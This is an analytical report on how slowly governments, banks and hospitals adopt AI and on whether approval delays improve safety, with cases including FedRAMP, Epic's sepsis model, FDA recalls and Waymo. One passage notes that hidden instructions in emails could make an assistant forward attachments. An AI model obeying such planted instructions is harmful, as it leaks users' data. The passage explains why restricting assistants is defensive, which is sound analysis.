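GSA has responded by negotiating once for all agencies, through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at prices so low that cost was unlikely to delay adoption. Anthropic was still charging agencies $1 per user in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). The $1 price ended that autumn. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new terms, which also cover state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

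Even with a 40% discount, the new price is a large increase from $1. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so work on the budget for the year that began in October 2026 would have started around April 2025, four months before the first of these deals. Agencies that took up Claude at $1 may now have to find the money elsewhere or reduce the number of users.

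### Banks: no approval in advance, and no clear standard

US banks, rather than their regulators, approve models before use, and examiners later check whether the banks did this properly. Since 2011 banks have followed federal guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or treating customers wrongly because a model is mistaken or misused. A typical model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Staff who did not build it examine its assumptions, data and past predictions before the bank relies on it, and again after any material change.

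The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, describes the approach as risk-based. Both exclude generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

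The exception lets banks use language models without meeting the federal model-risk standard, but it also leaves them unsure what examiners will want to see, so a cautious bank might wait. Checking a rented language model in the traditional way is hard in any case, because the bank's staff cannot inspect its training data or weights.

Regulators have begun giving examiners instructions for inspecting banks' use of AI. OCC (2026) has published a framework for examining how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence" in work such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It covers the permitted purpose of each use, its risk tier, testing, and human control. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar set of questions and risk tiers. These documents may in time produce a common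 procedure. There seems to be no published figure for how long a bank takes to validate a model, so nobody outside the banks can tell whether the delay is getting shorter.

### Why office tools arrive first

The delay is short where a general-purpose model helps a person with office work, and long where software acts on a patient, an aircraft or a military target. This is partly sensible, because someone reads a draft letter before it goes out, while a pilot approaching a runway has only seconds to notice a wrong instruction.

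But the kind of evidence an approval requires explains the pattern better than the danger does. A security review can reuse most of a large cloud company's earlier answers, while aircraft certification needs years of data on how often a function fails. A general-purpose language model has no specific function whose failures reviewers can test for. GSA is an exception. Its USAi platform gives agencies chatbots from several developers, and GSA runs the leading models through the same performance tests before signing long contracts for it, though partly to see whether a new version is worth the higher price.

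Several cases don't fit the pattern, but the kind of evidence involved explains them too. UpDoc's insulin software affects the body directly, but the FDA cleared it in 85 days by comparing it with an older device. Maven, which was already authorised, changed its language models within months. The Department of Veterans Affairs can wait two years for harmless software because contract rules apply regardless of risk.

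Software that reaches an agency quickly is sometimes used for high-stakes work. Brookings found that about half of the Social Security Administration's reported AI uses in 2025 supported public services and benefits processing, and over a third of the Department of Homeland Security's supported law enforcement. Agencies across the government classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. They are supposed to report how they test and monitor these uses, but some of that information was missing for more than 85% of those already in operation.

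### Lag times speed

How far a delay leaves an institution behind depends on how fast the technology moves in the meantime. As a rough rule:

capability gap = access lag × speed of progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over a quarter of a point a week. At that rate, the best score rises about 2 points during an eight-week lag, like that of Gemini 3.1 Pro at the Pentagon. It rises about 8 points in 30 weeks, roughly the time ChatGPT took to reach the Pentagon after the announcement, and about 28 points over a two-year contract.

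A shorter lag narrows the gap only if progress does not speed up by the same factor. If officials cut the lag from eight weeks to four but the index started to rise by 28 points a year, staff would still be about 2 points behind. If FedRAMP's review really fell from a year to five weeks, progress would have to become ten times faster to cancel the gain. A doubling would cancel the gain from the Pentagon's move from eight weeks towards its 30-day target.

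The formula gives an average, but the real gap changes in jumps. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 points, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is more than four months of progress at the average rate. An agency using GPT-6 Astra went from no gap to a gap of 5 points on the day of the release.

The gap also depends on which suppliers an institution can use. Pentagon staff had Gemini while they waited for ChatGPT, so their gap was smaller than the 8 points that the wait for ChatGPT alone would suggest. The department's ban on Claude opens a gap whenever Anthropic has the best model, and the gap lasts until an approved company catches up. In November, OpenAI caught up in the public market in about a week, when GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the index, but Astra would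 still have to reach GenAI.mil.

Index points are also a crude measure of what an office loses by waiting for a newer model. A model may score 2 points higher because it is better at graduate-level physics, which doesn't help someone draft a travel policy, though 2 points could matter a good deal to a team that writes software. Index points are useful for comparing lags, but we can't use them to calculate the hours of work lost.

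### Routine use is growing more slowly

The best recent evidence on public bodies comes from the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies must publish each year. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the total for 2023 and 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports the White House budget office's own count of 3,611, up 105% from 2024. The growth rates differ because the budget office started from a 2024 total of 1,757, whereas Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130.

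Use of generative AI grew even faster, from a low base. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that agencies' use of it rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024. The Defense Department does not have to submit a list, so these numbers exclude the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil.

Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who worked on the Brookings analysis, whether agencies were using more AI or just declaring more of it, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA". NASA's list had grown unusually fast. Many of the uses are not in regular operation. The budget office counted 1,818 of them, about half, as deployed or piloted. Among those whose stage is known, Brookings found that nearly 60% were pilots or had not started.

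The lists also count uses rather than people, so a chatbot open to 100,000 staff can count once, as can a tool that three analysts tried in March. User counts, like those for GenAI.mil, can overstate use because they include people who log in once a month. FedRAMP has similar trouble measuring use of the services it has certified under 20x. In a blog post that Will quotes, it said that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to demonstrate this.

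It is less clear whether the delay is getting shorter for private firms. Narayanan's 2025 estimate that AI was used in 0.5–3.5% of work hours includes them but is now old. A bank or an insurer can buy a chatbot without FedRAMP authorization or a two-year award process, so if use at such firms stayed low, slow approval could not be the main cause.

A faster security review would remove little of what holds federal agencies back. Technologists whose pilots spread told Brookings that having a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment mattered a great deal. Specialist staff are also scarce. Since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, and it dismissed many recent recruits, probably including some AI specialists, in that year's staff cuts. Contractors were involved in 72% of the AI uses in full operation but only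 about half of those still in progress, which may mean that agencies can build a prototype themselves but struggle to run it for thousands of people.

Older technologies stayed stable long enough for an agency to plan, test and expand over several years. AI models change faster, so a pilot that starts today can be out of date before it reaches most of the staff. An agency that restarts its pilot for every new model could get each one as soon as it is released and still never reach routine use.

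### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

In September 2026, Vincent reported a US official's complaints about GenAI.mil. The official, who pays for a personal Claude subscription, estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems, and attributed the difference to the government systems having no programming interface (API), agents or link to email.

Suppose someone has to turn forty emailed progress reports into a two-page briefing. An agent with access to the inbox can find the messages, extract the figures, notice that two reports disagree and write a draft. Someone with only a chat window has to open each email, paste its text into the chat, ask for a summary and copy the summary out. If this manual work takes three of the job's four hours, even a perfect model would save at most one hour. Getting a newer model within Hegseth's 30 days would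 hardly help this person.

The twelvefold figure is a weak measurement because it is one anonymous official's estimate for unspecified tasks, and the comparison involves a different model and probably a faster computer. Even a threefold difference, though, would be much larger than expected from a model two months out of date. The complaint about agents cannot apply to every kind, since a photograph published with Vincent's article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build some in July.

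Civilian agencies have a milder version of the same problem. When OpenAI announced its authorisation in April, agencies could use GPT-5.5 at once but had to wait for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI promised to keep adding features and narrow the gap between its government and commercial products. In *Claude for Government is now generally available*, Anthropic offered its chatbot to everyone in government, but its coding agent and the link to Microsoft's office programs only in "early access".

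FedRAMP's rules make it likely that new models will continue to reach agencies before new features. A company can add a model and report it afterwards. If it adds an AI feature that handles federal data in a new way, such as by connecting to another company's service, it must give notice 30 business days before it starts and again 10 business days before. Linking a chatbot to an outside email system would probably fall under this rule. New features will therefore tend to arrive at least six weeks after new models, and agencies may then wait before switching them on.

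The extra care is justified because an assistant that reads a civil servant's email also reads messages from strangers, who can hide instructions in them, such as to forward the last ten attachments. A chat window into which a person pastes text exposes much less. The restrictions that take those hours from the official also stop a confused or manipulated model from acting on its own.

### Catching up, or falling further behind?

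Some evidence suggests that institutions are getting access to new models sooner. The first government edition of ChatGPT came about two years after the public one, but in April 2026 agencies got OpenAI's newest model at the same time as everybody else. Companies no longer need permission to update a cleared service, and GSA has negotiated prices for the whole federal government and now for states and towns. The best evidence of faster access comes from GSA and OpenAI, which both want it to be true, but the rule change is a matter of record. That change applies only to cloud software, and nothing comparable has happened for aircraft or weapons.

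A lag in adoption doesn't by itself support the view that unused capability is growing because models improve faster than institutions learn to use them. If progress is steady and the lag is constant, an institution six months behind stays about 7 points behind on Epoch's index. The gap grows only if progress accelerates or the lag lengthens. Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch's earlier trend, which may be a sign of acceleration, but it is only one data point.

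The stronger argument that unused capability is growing concerns functions that an institution does not permit at all, because the delay in using them grows until the institution permits them. Much of the recent improvement in AI is in agents that work for hours across many programs, and an official limited to a chat window gets little of it, whichever model the chat window uses. By this measure, the Pentagon official who pays for Claude is probably further behind the public in late 2026 than a colleague with no chatbot was in early 2023, when the public could only chat.

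How much the delay matters depends on the work. A benefits office has no use for much of what the newest models can do, so it loses nothing by going without those abilities. But agents are meant for reading files, filling in forms and passing results from one program to another, which are a large part of office work everywhere. Access has clearly improved, and routine use has grown, though unevenly. The permissions staff have to let the tools act seem to have fallen further behind what the tools can do, although the evidence for that is one official's account and a few product announcements.

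Better evidence should be available soon, because once FedRAMP's notification rules become compulsory in 2027, each company must keep a year of its change notices on file, with a description of every significant change. Agencies could compare the notices with public release dates to measure how far behind they are on models and on features separately.

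## Does waiting for approval make AI safer, and what does it cost?

Waiting makes an AI system safer if people find and fix its faults in the meantime. Office chatbots improve while an agency waits for them because millions of other people are already using them. A system whose faults appear only where it is deployed, such as an alarm whose accuracy depends on one hospital's patients and habits, improves much less. Waiting also causes harm when the system would have prevented accidents, and for driverless taxis on city streets that harm now looks large.

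### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

The best-known argument that slow adoption protects people comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. It argues that safety, organisational change and law limit how quickly people can adopt AI, most tightly where errors would do the most harm.

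Their evidence on safety starts with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still use decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression, and none uses a transformer. The main reason, they argue, is that engineers testing a complex model cannot foresee everything it will meet in use. Driverless cars ran into a similar limit. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle because engineers could let them practise on public roads only a little at a time.

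Organisations also change slowly. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, and factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Laws such as the FDA's medical device rules slow adoption further.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm comes from deployment, slow adoption lets people find a fault in a few places before it spreads, and gives them time to respond. Other researchers dispute that premise, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first.

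Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that assessing risks in advance suits AI poorly, because many of the risks are hard to see before anyone uses the system. They do not defend long approvals, and would put more effort into resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

### What a delay does by itself

Requiring approval could make AI safer in four ways. A faulty system reaches fewer people while it waits. Reviewers, other customers and the developer have time to gather evidence. Officials can refuse a system that fails. And the application names someone who vouches for the system's safety, so investigators know whom to hold responsible after an accident.

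Delay itself makes AI safer only by reducing exposure to it. Waiting in a queue for a year adds no evidence unless someone is running tests. An agency could refuse a system, or make someone responsible for it, after a one-week review. When the Department of Veterans Affairs takes two years to award a contract, it keeps both good and bad software from veterans during that time.

### Ten incidents in the first year

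The effect of waiting on safety depends heavily on where the learning happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system causes 10 incidents in its first year of use, and the rate then halves every year as engineers correct its faults. Over five years it causes about 19 incidents (10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625). Now suppose one country's regulator makes everyone there wait two years before using it.

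| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wait | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Two-year wait, engineers learn from users elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Two-year wait, engineers learn only from use in this country | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

If engineers learn from users elsewhere, the wait prevents about 15 of the 19 incidents. If they learn only from use in the country that waited, it prevents about two, and only because the count stops after five years. Over a long enough period, the total approaches 20 with or without the wait, so the delay only postpones the harm.

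Most real systems improve both over time and with local use. If the incident rate fell by about 30% for each calendar year and by another 30% for each year of local use, a two-year wait would leave about 9 incidents.

Office chatbots come closest to the case where engineers can learn about a system's faults from its use elsewhere. By the time ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the public had been finding its faults for nearly four years. That experience helps with general faults, such as invented references, but not much with mistakes specific to military paperwork.

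Aircraft functions and driverless cars are closer to the case where engineers learn only from use, since a camera system has to see many real runways in varied weather before anyone knows what it misses. Military weapons are probably closer still, because few others operate the same equipment. Medical devices fall in between, because a software fault is the same in every hospital but patients and working habits differ.

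Learning from use elsewhere also depends on other people not waiting, as it did when the FDA delayed thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept asking for more safety data on the sedative, which doctors in Europe were already prescribing. Late in 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects, and the American applicant withdrew. The delay spared thousands of American families, but the evidence that justified it came from children born abroad. If every country had waited without running better tests, the first one to approve the drug would have discovered the harm in its own children.

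### Do device reviews catch faults?

Nobody can directly count the accidents that reviewers prevented, because the public record mostly covers products that passed. Researchers have instead studied what happened to devices after authorisation, especially recalls, in which a company corrects a product or takes it off the market.

The authorised devices often reached the market with little clinical evidence. Medical Xpress (2024) reports an analysis of more than 500 authorised AI tools, about half of which lacked published validation results from real patients.

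Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, the kind of fault that testing on patients is most likely to reveal. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

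Lee and colleagues then estimated that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, which covers 903 devices, also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. This only partly confirms the finding, because most of the devices must be the same in both studies.

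The link may not be causal, since a company that skips clinical tests may be careless in other ways. The type of company also mattered more than testing. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. Larger firms may also have more devices in use and better systems for collecting complaints, in which case some faults in smaller firms' products have gone unnoticed.

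In the same data, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly rate roughly halved twice, from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to 0.9%, much as in the invented example. People seem to find these faults by using the devices, so few would have been found during an extra year in the queue, though many might have been found during an extra year of testing on patients.

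Reviewers evidently missed faults in at least 60 devices. This is weak evidence against the review as a whole, because the studies cannot include products that companies repaired or abandoned when the FDA asked for more information. The review also created the public list and recall database that made these studies possible, and no such list exists for software that never goes through a review.

### A sepsis alarm without a review

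Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had switched the model on, though the FDA had not cleared it as a device.

Epic built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's records. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the test covered nearly 28,000 patients and over 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019.

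The results, published in 2021, were poor. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. It caught sepsis that a clinician had missed in only 7% of patients with the condition. MedCity News (2021) put the model's accuracy at 63%, "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed, on a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk. Random guessing would score 50%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight such patients to find one case.

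Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to a mistake in the data. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. It is useless as a warning on the ward, because the doctor already suspects it. A later test supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

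Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, it objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had used a different definition of sepsis, and had overlooked two studies of the model's performance. The calibration objection has some force, since Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But calibration changes the threshold for an alert, which can't fix a model that ranks untreated patients at random.

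Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis model to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt complex AI slowly. It fits their argument badly, because treating sepsis is among the most consequential work in medicine and the safety limit they describe did not stop the model from spreading to more than half of US hospitals. Years of use did not correct the fault quickly either, since few hospitals were measuring it, whereas the incident rate in the invented example halves each year because somebody is looking for faults.

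An FDA 510(k) review might well have missed the mistake, because the old records used for testing would have contained the same antibiotic orders and produced the same inflated score. A trial that ran the software silently alongside live care, a method the FDA is now considering for generative AI, would probably have exposed it within months. A review would at least have required Epic to file evidence for its claims, and a regulator could have ordered a correction.

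### What waiting costs: Waymo

The invented example includes only the harm the system does. Many systems also prevent harm, and a two-year wait loses two years of that benefit. If engineers learn from users elsewhere, the wait avoids 15 incidents, so it reduces total incidents only if the system would have prevented fewer than 7.5 a year. If they learn only from local use, the wait avoids about two, so it does not reduce the total if the system would have prevented even one a year.

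The best data on a system that prevents harm come from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until July 2026, and people had driven those miles at the usual crash rate, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes.

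This is Waymo's own analysis, though it uses federally required crash reports and Waymo publishes the data. Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It did not adjust the figure for serious injuries, where the comparison favours its cars even more. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

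An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that, of the crashes reported in about 50 million driverless miles, 64 would have required a human driver to call the police.

Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to argue against waiting for driverless cars to be perfect. The study compared releasing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with holding them back for years until they are much safer. It found that early release prevented more harm, partly because the cars improve by driving, so a long wait delays the improvement.

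A critic quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* finds this kind of argument too easy, since a drug company cannot skip trials of a cancer medicine on the ground that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. As the comparison with drugs shows, Waymo's figures cannot settle whether a regulator in the early years could have known that its cars would turn out well. Waymo's average also pools every software version it has used, and most of the miles are recent, so it is weak evidence of how safe the first cars were.

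### California's freeway bar

The figures also cover only surface streets, and in November 2026 Waymo's cars made mistakes on freeways. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

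California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, effective 11 November. The department had already required corrective steps, and it blamed "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, ending the service in all five areas that had it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had already halted freeway rides once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

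A car that crashes much less often than human drivers on city streets can still drive into a closed lane at freeway speed. Construction closures are rare, so they hardly affect an average over 271 million miles, but a single crash in one could kill a road crew. Regulators had approved the freeway driving, which did not prevent these incidents. They were able to act within a week of the construction incident because the cars needed a permit, and they could restrict one kind of road without giving up the safety gains on the others.

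Narayanan and Kapoor think the threat of losing a permit is a large part of why careful self-driving car companies have done well. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and then fell behind. They call the regulators' approach light-touch, with several agencies collecting evidence and setting standards. For a system that learns mainly from use, this approach may be better than a long wait followed by one large decision.

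### The older argument about drugs

Economists have debated the harm caused by slow approval since the 1970s, mostly in medicine. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easy to identify, and newspapers write about them, while patients who die because a good drug came late usually never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a drug too early, so critics expect them to move more slowly than is best for patients.

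After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing and late medicines than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and that new drugs had also become scarcer in Britain, where the law did not apply.

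At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain with the United States and described an American "drug lag". British doctors were prescribing several heart drugs called beta-blockers years before American doctors could. One of them, practolol, turned out to damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The lag delayed Americans' access to the good beta-blockers but also protected them from practolol.

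Waiting for approval may produce less useful evidence about AI than about medicines. A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, so every year of waiting adds evidence about the product patients will take. An AI company can release several better versions during a two-year review, so the evidence may describe a model that its maker has already replaced.

### How approval can keep an old model in use

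When every change needs a new approval, a company has a reason to leave an approved system alone. Users then keep the old version's faults, including security holes that attackers have since learned to exploit.

In the invented example, freezing the system can cancel the whole safety benefit of waiting. Suppose engineers learn from users elsewhere and the country waits two years, then adopts a system that causes 2.5 incidents a year. If its makers never update it, it will have caused 20 incidents by the end of the tenth year, the same number as a system that the country adopted on the first day and updated every year.

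Change control plans reduce this problem for medical devices, but aviation has nothing as flexible. Institutions can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with any regulator. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious. Replacing it would require many organisations to change together.

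An old model is sometimes the better choice, though. The regressions that courts and insurers use are simple enough for an outsider to check each input, and an auditor of the sepsis model would have spotted the antibiotic orders much sooner if its list of inputs had been short. Keeping an old system is most dangerous when it faces attackers or when the world has changed since it was trained, and much less dangerous when the task is stable and people understand how the system fails.

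### Could slow approval cause its own removal?

Long procedures also carry a political risk. If an approval takes years and seems to achieve little, leaders may abolish all of it, including the useful parts. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, calls the American government's attachment to process a "procedure fetish". He argues that agencies follow procedures to earn legitimacy and then lose it by performing badly. One of Narayanan's slides shows a scale from "hasty adoption" to "runaway bureaucracy".

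Two recent cases offer some support for the idea that slow approval turns officials against the rules. Hegseth's January memo called both testing and contracting rules "blockers", although testing, unlike most contracting rules, produces evidence about a model's behaviour. FedRAMP's leaders cited the burden on companies as a reason to stop requiring prior permission for significant changes. Neither case proves that slowness was the cause. The Pentagon's leadership also wanted speed because of rivalry with China, and might have attacked a two-month procedure just as hard.

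Governments that hurry can get bad results too. New York City released a chatbot for businesses that told them to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the city had evidently not tested it enough. Failures like this reduce public trust in government and can lead governments to bring back the slow procedures.

The usual reply to the political objection is that a review can be shorter without being weaker, and the FDA's experience with drugs is the best test of that claim. A 1992 law let the agency hire more reviewers with fees from drug companies, in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became much faster. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that earlier access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to unsafe drugs.

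The deadlines may have done some harm, however. Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Their finding suggests that extra reviewers speed up a review without much loss, whereas a fixed date can push officials to approve a file they have not finished reading. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models works like a fixed date, and Hegseth's memo paired it with a board that can waive tests.

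A review can also be short because it requires little evidence, as when the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software without clinical testing. To address thin evidence in general, Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring tests on patients before sale or granting clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirming data.

An expiring clearance keeps the first review short and puts pressure on the company to keep measuring. The present system applies little such pressure. In the recall data, 59% of recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. But hospitals come to depend on a device, so officials may hesitate to switch it off when the company misses its deadline.

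Officials could also limit a new system's scale during the first years, as Waymo does when it moves from closed courses to phased tests on public roads. In the case where engineers learn only from local use, suppose the regulator allows the system at a tenth of full scale for two years. It causes 1 incident in the first year and 0.5 in the second. If the small trial teaches engineers as much as full use would have, the system then causes 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 incidents in the next three years at full scale, for a total of about 6, compared with 17.5 under a full two-year ban.

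That assumes a lot, because rare faults take longer to show up in a small trial. But even if engineers learned only as much from two years at a tenth of full scale as from one year of full use, the total would still be about 10. The limit has to be enforced, and somebody has to count the incidents. Hospitals also adopted the sepsis model gradually, but the fault survived because so few of them were checking.

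## What do people use while approved AI is unavailable?

People mostly use public chatbots, often on free personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of workers who do this between a fifth and three quarters, depending on the question. Slow approval is one cause, but unapproved use continues in organisations that have supplied a tool, so faster approval would probably reduce it without ending it.

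### How a delay moves use elsewhere

Suppose a council officer has to summarise 60 letters objecting to a new road by Friday. The council is buying a chatbot, but the contract will not be ready until spring. A free public chatbot on the officer's own phone would do the job in minutes. The officer would benefit at once, but a leak would mainly harm the people who wrote the letters.

Many employees see little wrong with using unapproved AI, usually called "shadow AI". The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 British and American employees (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026).

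Staff can get around an approval process only if they can obtain the tool themselves. They can open an unapproved chatbot in a browser, but a pilot cannot add a neural network to an airliner's autopilot, so aircraft certification does keep learned functions out of the aircraft's own systems.

Whether a wait reduces harm depends on how many would-be users turn to an unapproved tool in the meantime, and how much riskier each of them is on that tool. As an invented example, suppose 40% use a personal account while they wait, and each is three times as likely to cause harm there as on the approved tool. The wait then increases total harm by 20% (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). If only 20% use a personal account, the wait cuts harm by 40%. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use unapproved tools, but there is hardly any data on how much riskier they are when they do.

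### Clinicians

The best evidence on doctors comes from Britain. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 GPs. A quarter (249) had purposely used generative AI in some aspect of clinical practice, up from a fifth in a similar survey eleven months earlier. Of those users, 71% had used ChatGPT. They most often used the tools to write up appointments (35%), but 27% had asked for possible diagnoses (67 doctors, or about one in 15 of everyone surveyed) and 24% for treatment options.

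Few of these doctors were breaking a rule. Only 3% of the GPs said their employer had prohibited the tools, while 85% said it had not encouraged their use and 95% said it had given them no training. Most practices seem to have made no decision about the tools. Some of the use was probably approved, since 44 of the 249 users named Heidi Health, which practices can buy to write up consultations.

GPs whose employers had banned the tools reported more use than GPs whose employers had not. This is weak evidence that bans backfire, because only 35 GPs reported a ban, and some practices may have banned ChatGPT because they caught someone using it. Use was also higher where employers encouraged it, and the statistical evidence for that link was much stronger. The respondents were volunteers from a website for doctors, so the sample may overrepresent those comfortable with new software.

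In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to hospitals, surveyed 518 US health staff, half of them administrators, about unauthorised AI tools. Forty per cent had come across one where they worked, and one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17%, or about 90 people, had used one for any purpose. The company has an interest in persuading hospitals to buy approved products, but its figure is lower than those for office workers.

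### Soldiers and civil servants

Nobody seems to have published a survey of unapproved AI use in the armed forces, so the evidence is indirect. A security expert interviewed by ITPro recalled reports that Pentagon staff used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days after its launch before the department blocked it. Staff also used unapproved tools before such chatbots were available. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed seven earlier reports on how staff followed the rules on security, messaging and record-keeping. In one of them, some staff sent home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic said they had used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones for work.

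Unauthorised AI tools remain a concern even though approved chatbots are now available. According to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned in June 2026 that unauthorised tools could leak data. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, which may produce the first real figures.

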